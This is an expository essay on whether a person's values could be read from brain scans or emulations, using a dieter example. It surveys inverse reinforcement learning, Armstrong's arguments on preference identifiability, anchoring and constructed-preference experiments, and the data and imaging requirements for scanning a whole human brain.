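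Watching people in varied conditions helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways is guaranteed to carry over to new ones, even if the observer never fully identifies the true reward function. (Technically, the environments' transition matrices must be linearly independent.)

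*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a more general setting. In that theorem, rewards for things that have no chance of happening can also take any value, because they never affect what anyone does. If nobody ever offers the dieter the weight-loss drug, every possible attitude to it fits the record. A scan could help if it led to an emulation, since researchers could offer the emulation the drug.

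Other researchers have weakened the assumption that the person chooses well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies how to recover goals from several people, none of whom behaves optimally. The method produces a set of possible reward functions instead of just one. It still requires a normative assumption, because someone must specify in advance, as a number, how far short of optimal each person might fall. If researchers assumed that the dieter's choices were nearly optimal when they weren't, the dieter's real goal could be missing from the set.

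A person's beliefs can be as uncertain as their desires. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers people who rate the behaviour of an AI that may be more capable than they are, and proposes modelling what the raters believe the AI did. If the dieter gives a meal plan five stars, they may like the plan or may not have noticed that it contains no lunch. The rating alone doesn't show which, so someone has to supply a model of the dieter's beliefs.

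Some researchers aim for less than the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering it exactly can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies, and studies how to find a reward function that would lead to approximately the same strategic behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take, given every model of the world that fits its past behaviour. These aims may be enough for predicting what someone will do, but an AI trying to help the dieter needs more, because the readings in the table all give the same predictions.

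### What a scan adds to behaviour

These results all concern behaviour, but a scan also shows the mechanism that produces it. In the comments on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

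Armstrong answers by distinguishing three levels of access to an agent. An observer with black-box access can test what the agent does in any situation but can't look inside. With white-box access, the observer can see the algorithm, meaning each internal step and how the steps connect. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows what the parts do, through labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A programmer who opens a program in which random strings have replaced all the names has white-box access, but would need the original names to have structured access.

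A perfect scan of the dieter's brain would provide white-box access. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for getting from the black box to the white box, but not for labelling the white box's parts. The simplest labelling may be one in which the "action selector" includes almost the whole brain, while "beliefs" and "preferences" are thin wires that pass information along. This labelling again describes a person who wants nothing, even though it is based on the brain's internal structure.

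Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show the value of looking inside the brain. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will.

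Someone who could read Alice's program might be able to tell what she wants, but the answer would depend on how the program's variables are named. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The second version suggests that she loves Bob and wants to lose to him, because it calls when the variable named "chance that Alice wins" is low. If that variable were renamed "chance that Bob wins", the same program would suggest that she wants Bob's money.

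An observer could test the name by checking when the number goes up. If it drops whenever Bob looks confident, "chance that Bob wins" is a poor name, unless Alice reads people exactly backwards. So the renamed program has the wrong goal and a matching wrong belief, which cancel out. To reject it, the observer has to assume that people's beliefs mostly follow the evidence, which few people would dispute but which doesn't come from the program.

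Even a completely known mechanism can leave the goal open. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal post by Armstrong, describes an agent with two buttons. It starts by pressing the first and switches to the other each time an outsider presses a third button, X. The agent might want to press the first button, and pressing X might be a kind of coercion. It might want to press the second, and pressing X might set it free. Or it might simply want to do what X indicates. Because the switching rule is the agent's entire program, further scanning could not decide between these interpretations.

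### Whether the brain's structure rules out the silly readings

The two-button agent is so simple that it may have no goals at all, and a brain has far more structure. The opposing argument is that planners and rewards could correspond to real parts of the brain rather than just summarise behaviour. If they do, changing the reward part from *R* to *R*′ and leaving the rest alone should change the person's behaviour to *p*(*R*′). Observing behaviour alone can't test this, but someone who understood the mechanism and could alter it might be able to.

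The interpretation that the dieter wants nothing is hard to defend. It assumes a planner that ignores rewards, so changing the dieter's goals should not change the dieter's behavior. But suppose experimenters weakened the brain activity that represents how good the cake will taste, and the dieter then reached for a pear. A defender could say the experimenters had altered the planner, but would then have to explain why the planner contains something that works just like a goal.

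The interpretation that the dieter wants to do exactly what they do has a similar problem. It assumes a greedy planner, which never looks ahead. If the scan showed the brain working through what would happen at tomorrow's weigh-in, and this affected the choice, that assumption would be wrong.

The opposite reading passes every such test. On that reading, the reward part holds −*R*, so when experimenters change *R* to *R*′, the predicted behaviour is −*p*(−*R*′), which equals *p*(*R*′). In the same way, a chess program that picks the move with the highest score plays the same moves as one that stores every score with a minus sign and picks the lowest. If we count whatever a system steers towards as its goal, the minus signs are only an odd notation. That seems a good rule, but it doesn't come from the scan.

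Armstrong isn't very worried about these particular readings. He says two bits of information would exclude them all, but other readings almost as strange would take their place. He also accepts that access to the brain makes the task easier, because researchers can label a region as involved in pleasure or memory. They would probably need fewer labels than someone who saw only behaviour, but would still need some. He suggests broader assumptions too, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises.

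One reader objected that people know their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in the brain, and a perfect simulation would contain it. Armstrong replied that people interpret themselves and others with a theory of mind, a built-in sense of what wanting and believing are like. An AI could use this theory of mind too, but to recognise it in the brain, the AI would already need some idea of what to look for.

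How much help the AI would need is an empirical question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These would let the AI make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. Without them, it might treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict.

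A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. The dieter eats the cake but wouldn't approve of an assistant that kept offering it. If the same preferences underlie both the behavior and the approval, any difference between the two is probably due to bias. Martin accepted that this would still require some explicit information about what counts as a bias. Approval also has its own biases. For example, a dieter may disapprove of cake mainly because other people are listening.

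In the pessimistic scenario, the brain doesn't keep preferences and biases separate. Armstrong notes that moral feelings about purity use some of the same mechanisms as disgust, and that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number has a bias, but someone who pays more because it comes in a beautiful box may simply like beautiful boxes. A scan might show much the same process in both people. The dieter's case is at least as hard. The craving and the wish to lose weight both influence what the dieter does, and experimenters could strengthen or weaken either one to learn exactly how they compete. They would still have to decide whether the craving was one of the dieter's goals or an obstacle to them.

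## The view that there is no complete set of values to be read

The dieter's craving and the wish to lose weight both exist before anyone looks for them, even if a scan can't show which one should count. But the dieter may have no view of the weight-loss drug until somebody offers it. In that case, a scan made the day before would find no view, however good the scanner was.

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while answering, rather than retrieving one that already existed. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence for this in 1971, using pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been consulting a stored ranking, choosing and pricing should have given the same order.

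Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers take a position between two extreme schools, one that assumes preferences already exist and one that holds people build them to suit the task. In the middle position, people construct preferences when they are new to something, as the dieter is to the drug.

### Prices from social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know what ordinary goods are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer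 might lead to a real purchase.

The digits should have made no difference, but students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. This is an example of anchoring. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which they liked better but not how much they liked either.

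Students might have been unsure what a good keyboard costs, so in the next experiment Ariely and colleagues used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound played through headphones. After 132 participants had heard it for 30 seconds, one group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third was given no sum. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and did this nine times. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, though everyone knew what the sound was like. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, in nearly the same proportions.

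Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for a bottle of ordinary wine. If someone offers it to her for $25, the range doesn't determine whether she should accept, but she has to answer, and she says yes. When she is asked about a better wine a minute later, she reasons from that answer that it must be worth more than $25. Her later choices are consistent with one another because she remembers the earlier one, so their consistency isn't evidence that she had a price in mind to begin with.

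A further experiment, with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, shows how much a price can depend on which sound someone prices first. All the students priced a 300-second sound after pricing a shorter or longer one. Those who had started with 100 seconds adjusted upwards and asked for $5.56, while those who had started with 600 seconds adjusted downwards and asked for $3.65.

For read-out, the important point is that the answer depends on the question as well as on the person. If *b* is the state of the brain just before the question and *q* is everything about how someone asks it, then

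answer = *g*(*b*, *q*)

A perfect scan might reveal *g*, and an observer who also knew *q* could predict the woman's answer to the cent. But she had a price for the wine before the offer only if *g* gives the same result for every reasonable *q*. If it gives $12 after one irrelevant number and $27 after another, neither figure was in her brain beforehand for a scanner to find.

### How well the experiments have held up

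Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran a similar experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the original experiment, the correlation between the digits and the stated prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. When 79 of the Los Angeles students named selling prices, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. When another 78 named buying prices, all six were close to zero. The same manipulation had no effect on the value that students put on lotteries.

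Their students got a random number from a computer instead of using social security digits, and sat in a laboratory rather than a classroom. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tested whether such differences mattered, using 392 undergraduates. They found strong anchoring, around the middle of what earlier studies had reported, but the differences in procedure didn't explain why those studies disagreed. Anchors did have more effect when they fell among the prices people would normally give, which fits the idea of a range.

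In a 2014 paper, Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to replicate the experiment with the unpleasant sound, and their result was also weaker than the original. Yoon and colleagues list the attempt as a failure to replicate, while the Nottingham School of Economics, which issued the paper, describes the result as a more modest effect.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. They found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was larger when the anchor wasn't random and so might have been informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results on judgments of every kind, finds a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the anchor is a random number. A threefold difference in price from two meaningless digits therefore looks unusually large. Irrelevant numbers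 probably do shift people's prices, but often by much less.

Even the original results are consistent with people having some values to read. After the long sounds, the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as narrowly missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchor had changed their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. So a scan made beforehand might have found whether they disliked the noise more than a blood test, with only an exchange rate between noise and money missing.

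*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it. If that is right, sometimes there isn't even a positive or negative value to read. The drug is a harder case than either, because the dieter has to decide how much a lower weight is worth compared with a lifetime of enjoyable meals, and can't sample the result.

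### Gaps, changes and conflicts

People who doubt that there is a complete set of values to read often do not distinguish between the claims that values are incomplete, that they change, and that they conflict. Each claim has different implications for a scan made at a single moment.

Values are incomplete if, for some pair of outcomes, the person doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them. Philosophers distinguish such a gap from indifference by checking whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If the dieter were exactly indifferent about the drug, losing eleven kilos instead of ten should settle it. If the dieter still can't say, they weren't indifferent. A scan could in principle detect this gap, but it couldn't fill it. A decoder that always outputs a ranking would hide the gap, because its ranking for the drug would look the same as one the dieter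 really has.

A person whose values change may still have a complete set at any given time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that what people want shifts with age, hunger and their own choices. After a difficult choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A scan would then describe the person's values on the day it was made. Using it ten years later would require a new scan or a model of how the person changes. Extrapolated volition also requires such a model.

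A person's preferences can change while the rule that produces them stays the same. Suppose a dieter values anything not available immediately at 60% of its full worth. Cake at a party is worth 10, and a good result at the weigh-in the next day is worth 15. A week before the party, the dieter discounts both, compares 6 with 9, and plans to skip the cake. At the party, the cake is worth the full 10 and the weigh-in is still worth 9, so the dieter eats the cake. The preference has reversed, but a brain scan a week earlier could have revealed the rule, which predicts both choices.

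Conflict between values is a different problem, because the values may all be definite and lasting. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security. The dieter could want cake, intend to skip dinner and think of themselves as disciplined, all at the same time. A scan could find every layer, but an interpreter would still need a normative assumption about which one should prevail.

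The drug example may involve all three claims. The dieter's concerns for pleasure and weight conflict, the dieter has no settled trade-off between them, and answering the question may create a lasting one. But one claim can hold without another. Someone torn between cake and a diet may have no doubt about which matters more. A person who has never heard of the drug may have no view on it and feel no conflict.

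### Does the body have values too?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks a brain scan would also miss what he treats as the body's implicit preferences. He argues that the human body contains thousands of adaptations that the brain does not model and cannot put into words, such as those that regulate temperature and blood sugar, manage pregnancy and suppress tumours. These mechanisms have goals in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range. Miller says researchers would have to learn these preferences from evolutionary biology and medicine, because people cannot report them.

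In Miller's most persuasive example, a teenager with anorexia says that she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body shows signs of dangerous starvation. An AI that read only her stated preferences would help her starve. Miller also accepts that the brain's preferences should sometimes take priority over the body's, as when someone who is dying in severe pain has refused treatment that would keep the body alive.

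The obvious reply is that an adaptation's function is not something the person values. Storing fat in times of plenty presumably helped the dieter's ancestors survive famines, which explains why the mechanism exists, but the dieter wants to stop it. The thermostat standard is also too broad. Miller himself describes cancer cells as having selfish agendas, and a tumour is quite effective at promoting its own growth, but no one would count that growth among the patient's values.

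Most of his examples better support a point about what an AI would need to know to help someone. A pregnant woman who wants a healthy baby has that wish in her brain, but an AI would need to know a great deal about the placenta to help her. The girl with anorexia may also want to live, or may come to want it once she recovers, and her failing heart is relevant to that wish. The body affects what people want, through hunger hormones for example, so a scan of only the brain could miss a cause of a dieter's future cravings, but that doesn't mean it would miss a value the dieter holds now.

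### Values that generate answers

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a stronger reply to the claim that values are incomplete. He argues that people value most outcomes for the sake of other outcomes, so a modest number of basic values, together with beliefs about what leads to what, can determine how they value outcomes they have never considered. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin may never have thought about it, but De Font-Reaulx can infer the preference because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone cares about, such as health.

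This also answers part of Dennett's worry about storage, since the mother's brain needn't hold a separate record about falling pianos. A scan would have to capture the generator, which an interpreter could then run on new cases.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula. Let *r*(*o*) be the value an outcome *o* has in itself, and let *x* stand for each further outcome that *o* makes more or less likely. Then

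*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

If the absence of *x* counts as zero, the impact is the value of *x* multiplied by the change that *o* makes to its probability:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = *V*(*x*) × [*P*(*x* | *o*) − *P*(*x* | not *o*)]

To apply this to the drug, suppose the dieter values being slim at 6 and pleasure in food at 5, and cares about the drug only for its effects. The drug raises the chance of being slim from 0.3 to 0.9, which adds 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. It lowers the chance of enjoying food from 1 to 0, which subtracts 5. The total is −1.4, so the dieter is against the drug despite never having heard of it.

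The calculation needs a definite value for pleasure in food, and the anchoring experiments suggest that people may have only a range. If the dieter's range is 3 to 8, the total runs from +0.6 to −4.4, and the generator can't produce a definite answer. For the scorpion, almost any plausible numbers give the same answer. The generator therefore seems to cover a huge number of outcomes that nobody has thought about, but not those where important values are closely balanced, which are often the ones people would most like answered.

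De Font-Reaulx defines how much someone values an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought of, but the definition assumes there is one way they would judge each outcome. If their judgment depends on which number they saw a minute before, the definition picks out several values or none. He also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is nearly harmless. A scan could show that the smoker's wish for cigarettes depends on this mistake, but it would not settle whether an AI should help the smoker get them.

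### Preferences as a stand-in for values

De Font-Reaulx complains that an ordinary utility function records how much a person wants each outcome but not why. It can show that a woman values both being vaccinated and avoiding flu, but not that she wants the vaccine only to avoid flu. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader criticism of what they call the preferentist approach. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, summarise this approach as assuming that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

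Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common such assumptions are. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described values. They also classified 53% as treating values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because their readers agreed on the question only about half the time. The sample began with four well-known papers, most of them about training AI on human feedback, so the heavy emphasis on preferences is not surprising. Even so, a brain decoder trained on choices would have the same problem. It would learn which options people pick in a scanner, including any preferences they formed there, and its designers might then call the result those people's values.

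Kanwal and Tran worry that AI systems help to produce the preferences they are supposed to learn. They argue that asking people about their preferences affects those preferences, and that recommendation systems and companion chatbots shape what people notice and come to want. They propose judging an AI by how it changes a person's preferences over time, including whether the person would endorse the changes on reflection. Their paper offers a framework rather than a new experiment, but one of the anchoring experiments shows how the problem could arise. When Ariely and colleagues gave people three suggested prices in a row for three different sounds, the first price still influenced the third answer more than the third price did. Similarly, an AI that opened with a leading question about the drug could get a fairly arbitrary answer, then many more that agreed with it. Those answers would look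 like strong evidence of a stable value, even though the AI had helped to create that value.

### Telling a stored value from a constructed one

Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a value already existed. Accurate prediction isn't enough either, since an observer who knew the dieter's brain and the wording of the question might predict a preference the dieter hadn't yet constructed. A better test is whether researchers can predict answers from an earlier scan without knowing how the question will be worded. They could scan people and record a prediction, then show some of them a high number and others a low one before asking about the drug. They could also ask for the answer as a choice, a rating and a price. If the value was already stored, it should change little across these variations.

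If the dieter's view comes from a generator, it should still change in response to relevant facts. In the example above, a version of the drug that left half the dieter's pleasure in food would subtract 2.5 instead of 5, raising the total from −1.4 to +1.1. A dieter who turns down the original drug and accepts this one, whatever number came first, is behaving as expected if the view comes from a generator. Someone whose answer follows the number and ignores the new fact probably had no view before the question.

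Brain recordings could add evidence about when values form. Kanwal and Tran cite imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value. If the signal that predicts the dieter's answer appears only after the question and then persists, that would suggest the dieter constructed the value in response to the question. The signal's absence beforehand would be weaker evidence on its own, because the dieter might have had the basic values but not yet worked out what they implied.

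These tests are limited because a living person can hear a question for the first time only once. Researchers can compare groups, as the anchoring experiments do, but a difference between groups doesn't show which members already had an answer. An emulation would remove this limit, because researchers could restart it before each question, change only the irrelevant number and see how often the dieter's answer changed.

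## How fine a scan must be, and what scanning at that scale requires

Researchers would need a scan of the dieter's brain to build such an emulation, and nobody knows how detailed the scan would have to be. It might only have to show which neurons connect to which. Technicians can already record those connections in small pieces of dead tissue. It might also have to show the positions of single molecules, and no instrument comes close to recording those across a whole brain.

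Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, list eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain:

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level descriptions of information and how the brain processes it |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
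| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

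From level 4 on, each level adds to the one before. Level 2 uses connections between regions that all people share, so it would leave out nearly everything that distinguishes the dieter from anyone else. John Fiala, who drew up the original list at the workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to a brain would take at least level 4, while others there thought it would take level 5. In an informal poll, most participants expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought some parts might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. The poll is only a rough guide because the group was small and had an interest in the subject.

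A brain model can be large without being detailed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Its builders did not work from tracings of individual neurons. They used brain scans to set the density of neurons in each 3-millimetre cube and the probability that neurons in one cube connect to those in another, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled real fMRI data. After training, its predictions of how people rated emotional images correlated with the real ratings at about 0.66. That is a respectable result for such a coarse model, but predicting reactions to pictures is much easier than finding out how one person would trade pleasure in food against weight.

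### Where the detail can stop

An emulator that lets a new computer run an old computer's games copies the old machine's bits and ignores the electric currents that carry them. This works because small fluctuations in the currents don't change the bits' values. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They assume that the brain also has a scale, somewhere between atoms and whole regions, below which the details stop mattering. For example, a modeller might be able to represent a synapse by its strength and a rule for how that strength changes, without modelling its chemistry. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, because small eddies keep affecting large ones, and emulation would be infeasible if brains were the same.

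One reason for doubt is that experimenters have influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, so small causes can visibly affect behaviour. As with freebits, though, reading values doesn't require predicting every decision. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept an emulation that behaves differently from the original because of noise or chaos, as long as the original might have behaved that way under the same noise. The cut-off for values might therefore be coarser than for predicting single choices, though nobody has shown this.

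Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that behaves like a particular person. A typical-human emulation would prefer not to have a scorpion in the bedroom, but it would be little help with the weight-loss drug. An emulation of the dieter would have to keep most of the dieter's memories and skills, and its activity would have to resemble the dieter's more than anyone else's. This is still a fairly low standard for reading values, because an emulation could meet it and give the wrong answer about the drug.

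### What survives when activity stops

Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops for a while, yet long-term memories survive. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as evidence that the brain doesn't need continuous activity to keep existing memories. They also cite experiments with drugs that stop cells making proteins. These drugs disrupt a new memory if an animal gets them during training or shortly afterwards, but don't affect recall if it gets them six or more days later. Both findings suggest that lasting memories depend on fairly stable structures, and the wish to lose weight presumably does too.

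Most neuroscientists think synapses are the important structures. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but the matter is not settled. One complication is that dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where many of its synapses sit, disappear from some mature neurons in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines must therefore record where they belong. In a scan of a cold brain, spines might be missing even though the memories were intact.

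### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain would reveal

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rate was only 12% for the first group and 7% for the second, although the researchers offered $75 and $20, respectively, for a completed survey. The invitation didn't mention brain preservation or emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for either were over-represented.

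Of the participants, 70.5% agreed that lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details, are the main basis of long-term memory. Participants were also asked to imagine having a snapshot of a whole brain that included every biomolecule, along with whatever scientific techniques were needed to interpret it. Under those conditions, 45.6% agreed that it would be theoretically possible to read out at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed.

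When the researchers also asked what else might be necessary, the most popular answer, chosen by 46.5%, was recordings of changing activity. Information about the animal's experiences and mental states was chosen by 43%, which is close to Steven Rose's point that brain activity can be understood only in the context of a life. Only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties.

Participants also considered aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a real technique in which technicians fix a brain chemically and then store it at very low temperature. Assuming that the procedure had worked perfectly, they estimated the probability that the brain would still contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists had a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), though a difference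 of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

Participants' median estimate for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if researchers had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells while it was alive. Participants therefore thought on balance that structure leaves out something important about how an individual's neurons work.

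These opinions are about memories, not values. A password is either right or wrong, and recovering one would count as a success even if everything else was lost. Someone who recovered the dieter's memory of starting the diet might still not know how much the dieter cared about the diet.

### Does wiring predict behaviour?

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its connections in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing them by hand. The best models of the worm are still limited, which suggests that knowing the wiring isn't enough to emulate it. BAAIWorm, a model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simulates 136 of the neurons and a body, and it crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked their models of single cells against electrical recordings from only five neurons. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until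 the network's activity looked right, because the wiring diagram doesn't include those properties.

In a large experiment on living worms, researchers used light to switch on single neurons and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because some neurons influence others by releasing molecules that drift beyond the synapse, which the map does not show. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation of the worm includes them.

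Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Its adult brain has about 140,000 neurons, and models built from the complete connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In young zebrafish, a model based on wiring has predicted the activity of a circuit that controls eye position. But all healthy flies feed and groom in much the same way. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that the feeding model reproduces an instinct, not anything a particular fly had learned. The values that distinguish one person from another are more like learned behavior than instinct.

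Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. The largest map, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This piece is 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have fully checked only about 2% of its neurons. A similar piece of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery, contains about 16,000 neurons, and the original release included 104 that people had checked.

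The evidence suggests that wiring narrows down what a circuit can do without fully determining it. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. They list other things an emulation might need, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and ion concentrations, and say that only experiments can show which of these are necessary.

### How to scan tissue at the nanoscale

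The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow the axons and find the synapses, researchers want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across. Even that is too coarse for gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons, where the cells are about 2 nanometres apart.

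The process starts with fixation, in which technicians pump chemicals through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, locking the tissue in place before it decays. They then remove the brain, cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, and stain the slabs with heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to cell membranes and scatter electrons well.

The tissue then has to be imaged in still thinner layers, and there are two main ways to do this. In one, a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and a microscope images each section separately. In the other, the microscope images the surface of a block of tissue, a knife or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the process repeats. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives equally fine detail in all three directions but destroys the tissue it removes. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 electron beams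 at once.

Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from image to image. With one image every 20 nanometres, a millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. If the software made an average of one error every 50,000 steps, it would trace only 37% of such axons correctly from end to end. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one. People correct these errors by hand, which takes about 40 hours for the local branches of a single large neuron in the mouse cortex.

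Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue before imaging it. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 20-fold in each direction, details that were 12.5 nanometres apart end up 250 nanometres apart. The tissue's volume grows 8,000-fold, so a whole human brain, expanded in pieces, would fill about 9,600 litres.

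In a 2025 demonstration called LICONN, researchers used this method on mouse tissue and reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced neurons about as accurately as with an electron microscope. They could also label particular proteins and see gap junctions, which are both difficult with an electron microscope. The method was slow, taking 6.5 hours for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, though a faster microscope would shorten this.

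Some researchers hope to avoid most of the tracing by giving each neuron a barcode, a distinctive combination of proteins. The software could then recognise two ends of the same neuron even if a section between them was missing. But a virus usually has to deliver the genes for these proteins while the animal is alive, and the best current viruses reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

### The arithmetic for a human brain

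A centimetre is 10⁷ nanometres, so the brain's 1,200 cubic centimetres are 1,200 × 10²¹ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres. A voxel 10 nanometres across contains 1,000 cubic nanometres, which gives

1.2 × 10²⁴ / 10³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At one byte per voxel, a whole-brain scan would produce 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes. At two bytes, it would produce 2.4 zettabytes. Real data give a similar estimate. Scanning the cubic millimetre of human cortex produced about 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so scanning it would produce about 1.7 zettabytes. Using the 5 by 5 by 50 nanometre voxels that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought necessary would reduce the total by only about a fifth.

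One estimate put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes, so a single raw scan of 1.2 zettabytes would take up about 7.5% of it. Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the scan to about 9 exabytes. Large commercial data centres can hold several exabytes.

Imaging is a bigger obstacle. Allowing for breakdowns and changes of sample, a 91-beam microscope records 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the higher speed, a human brain would take

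1.2 × 10²¹ / (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds

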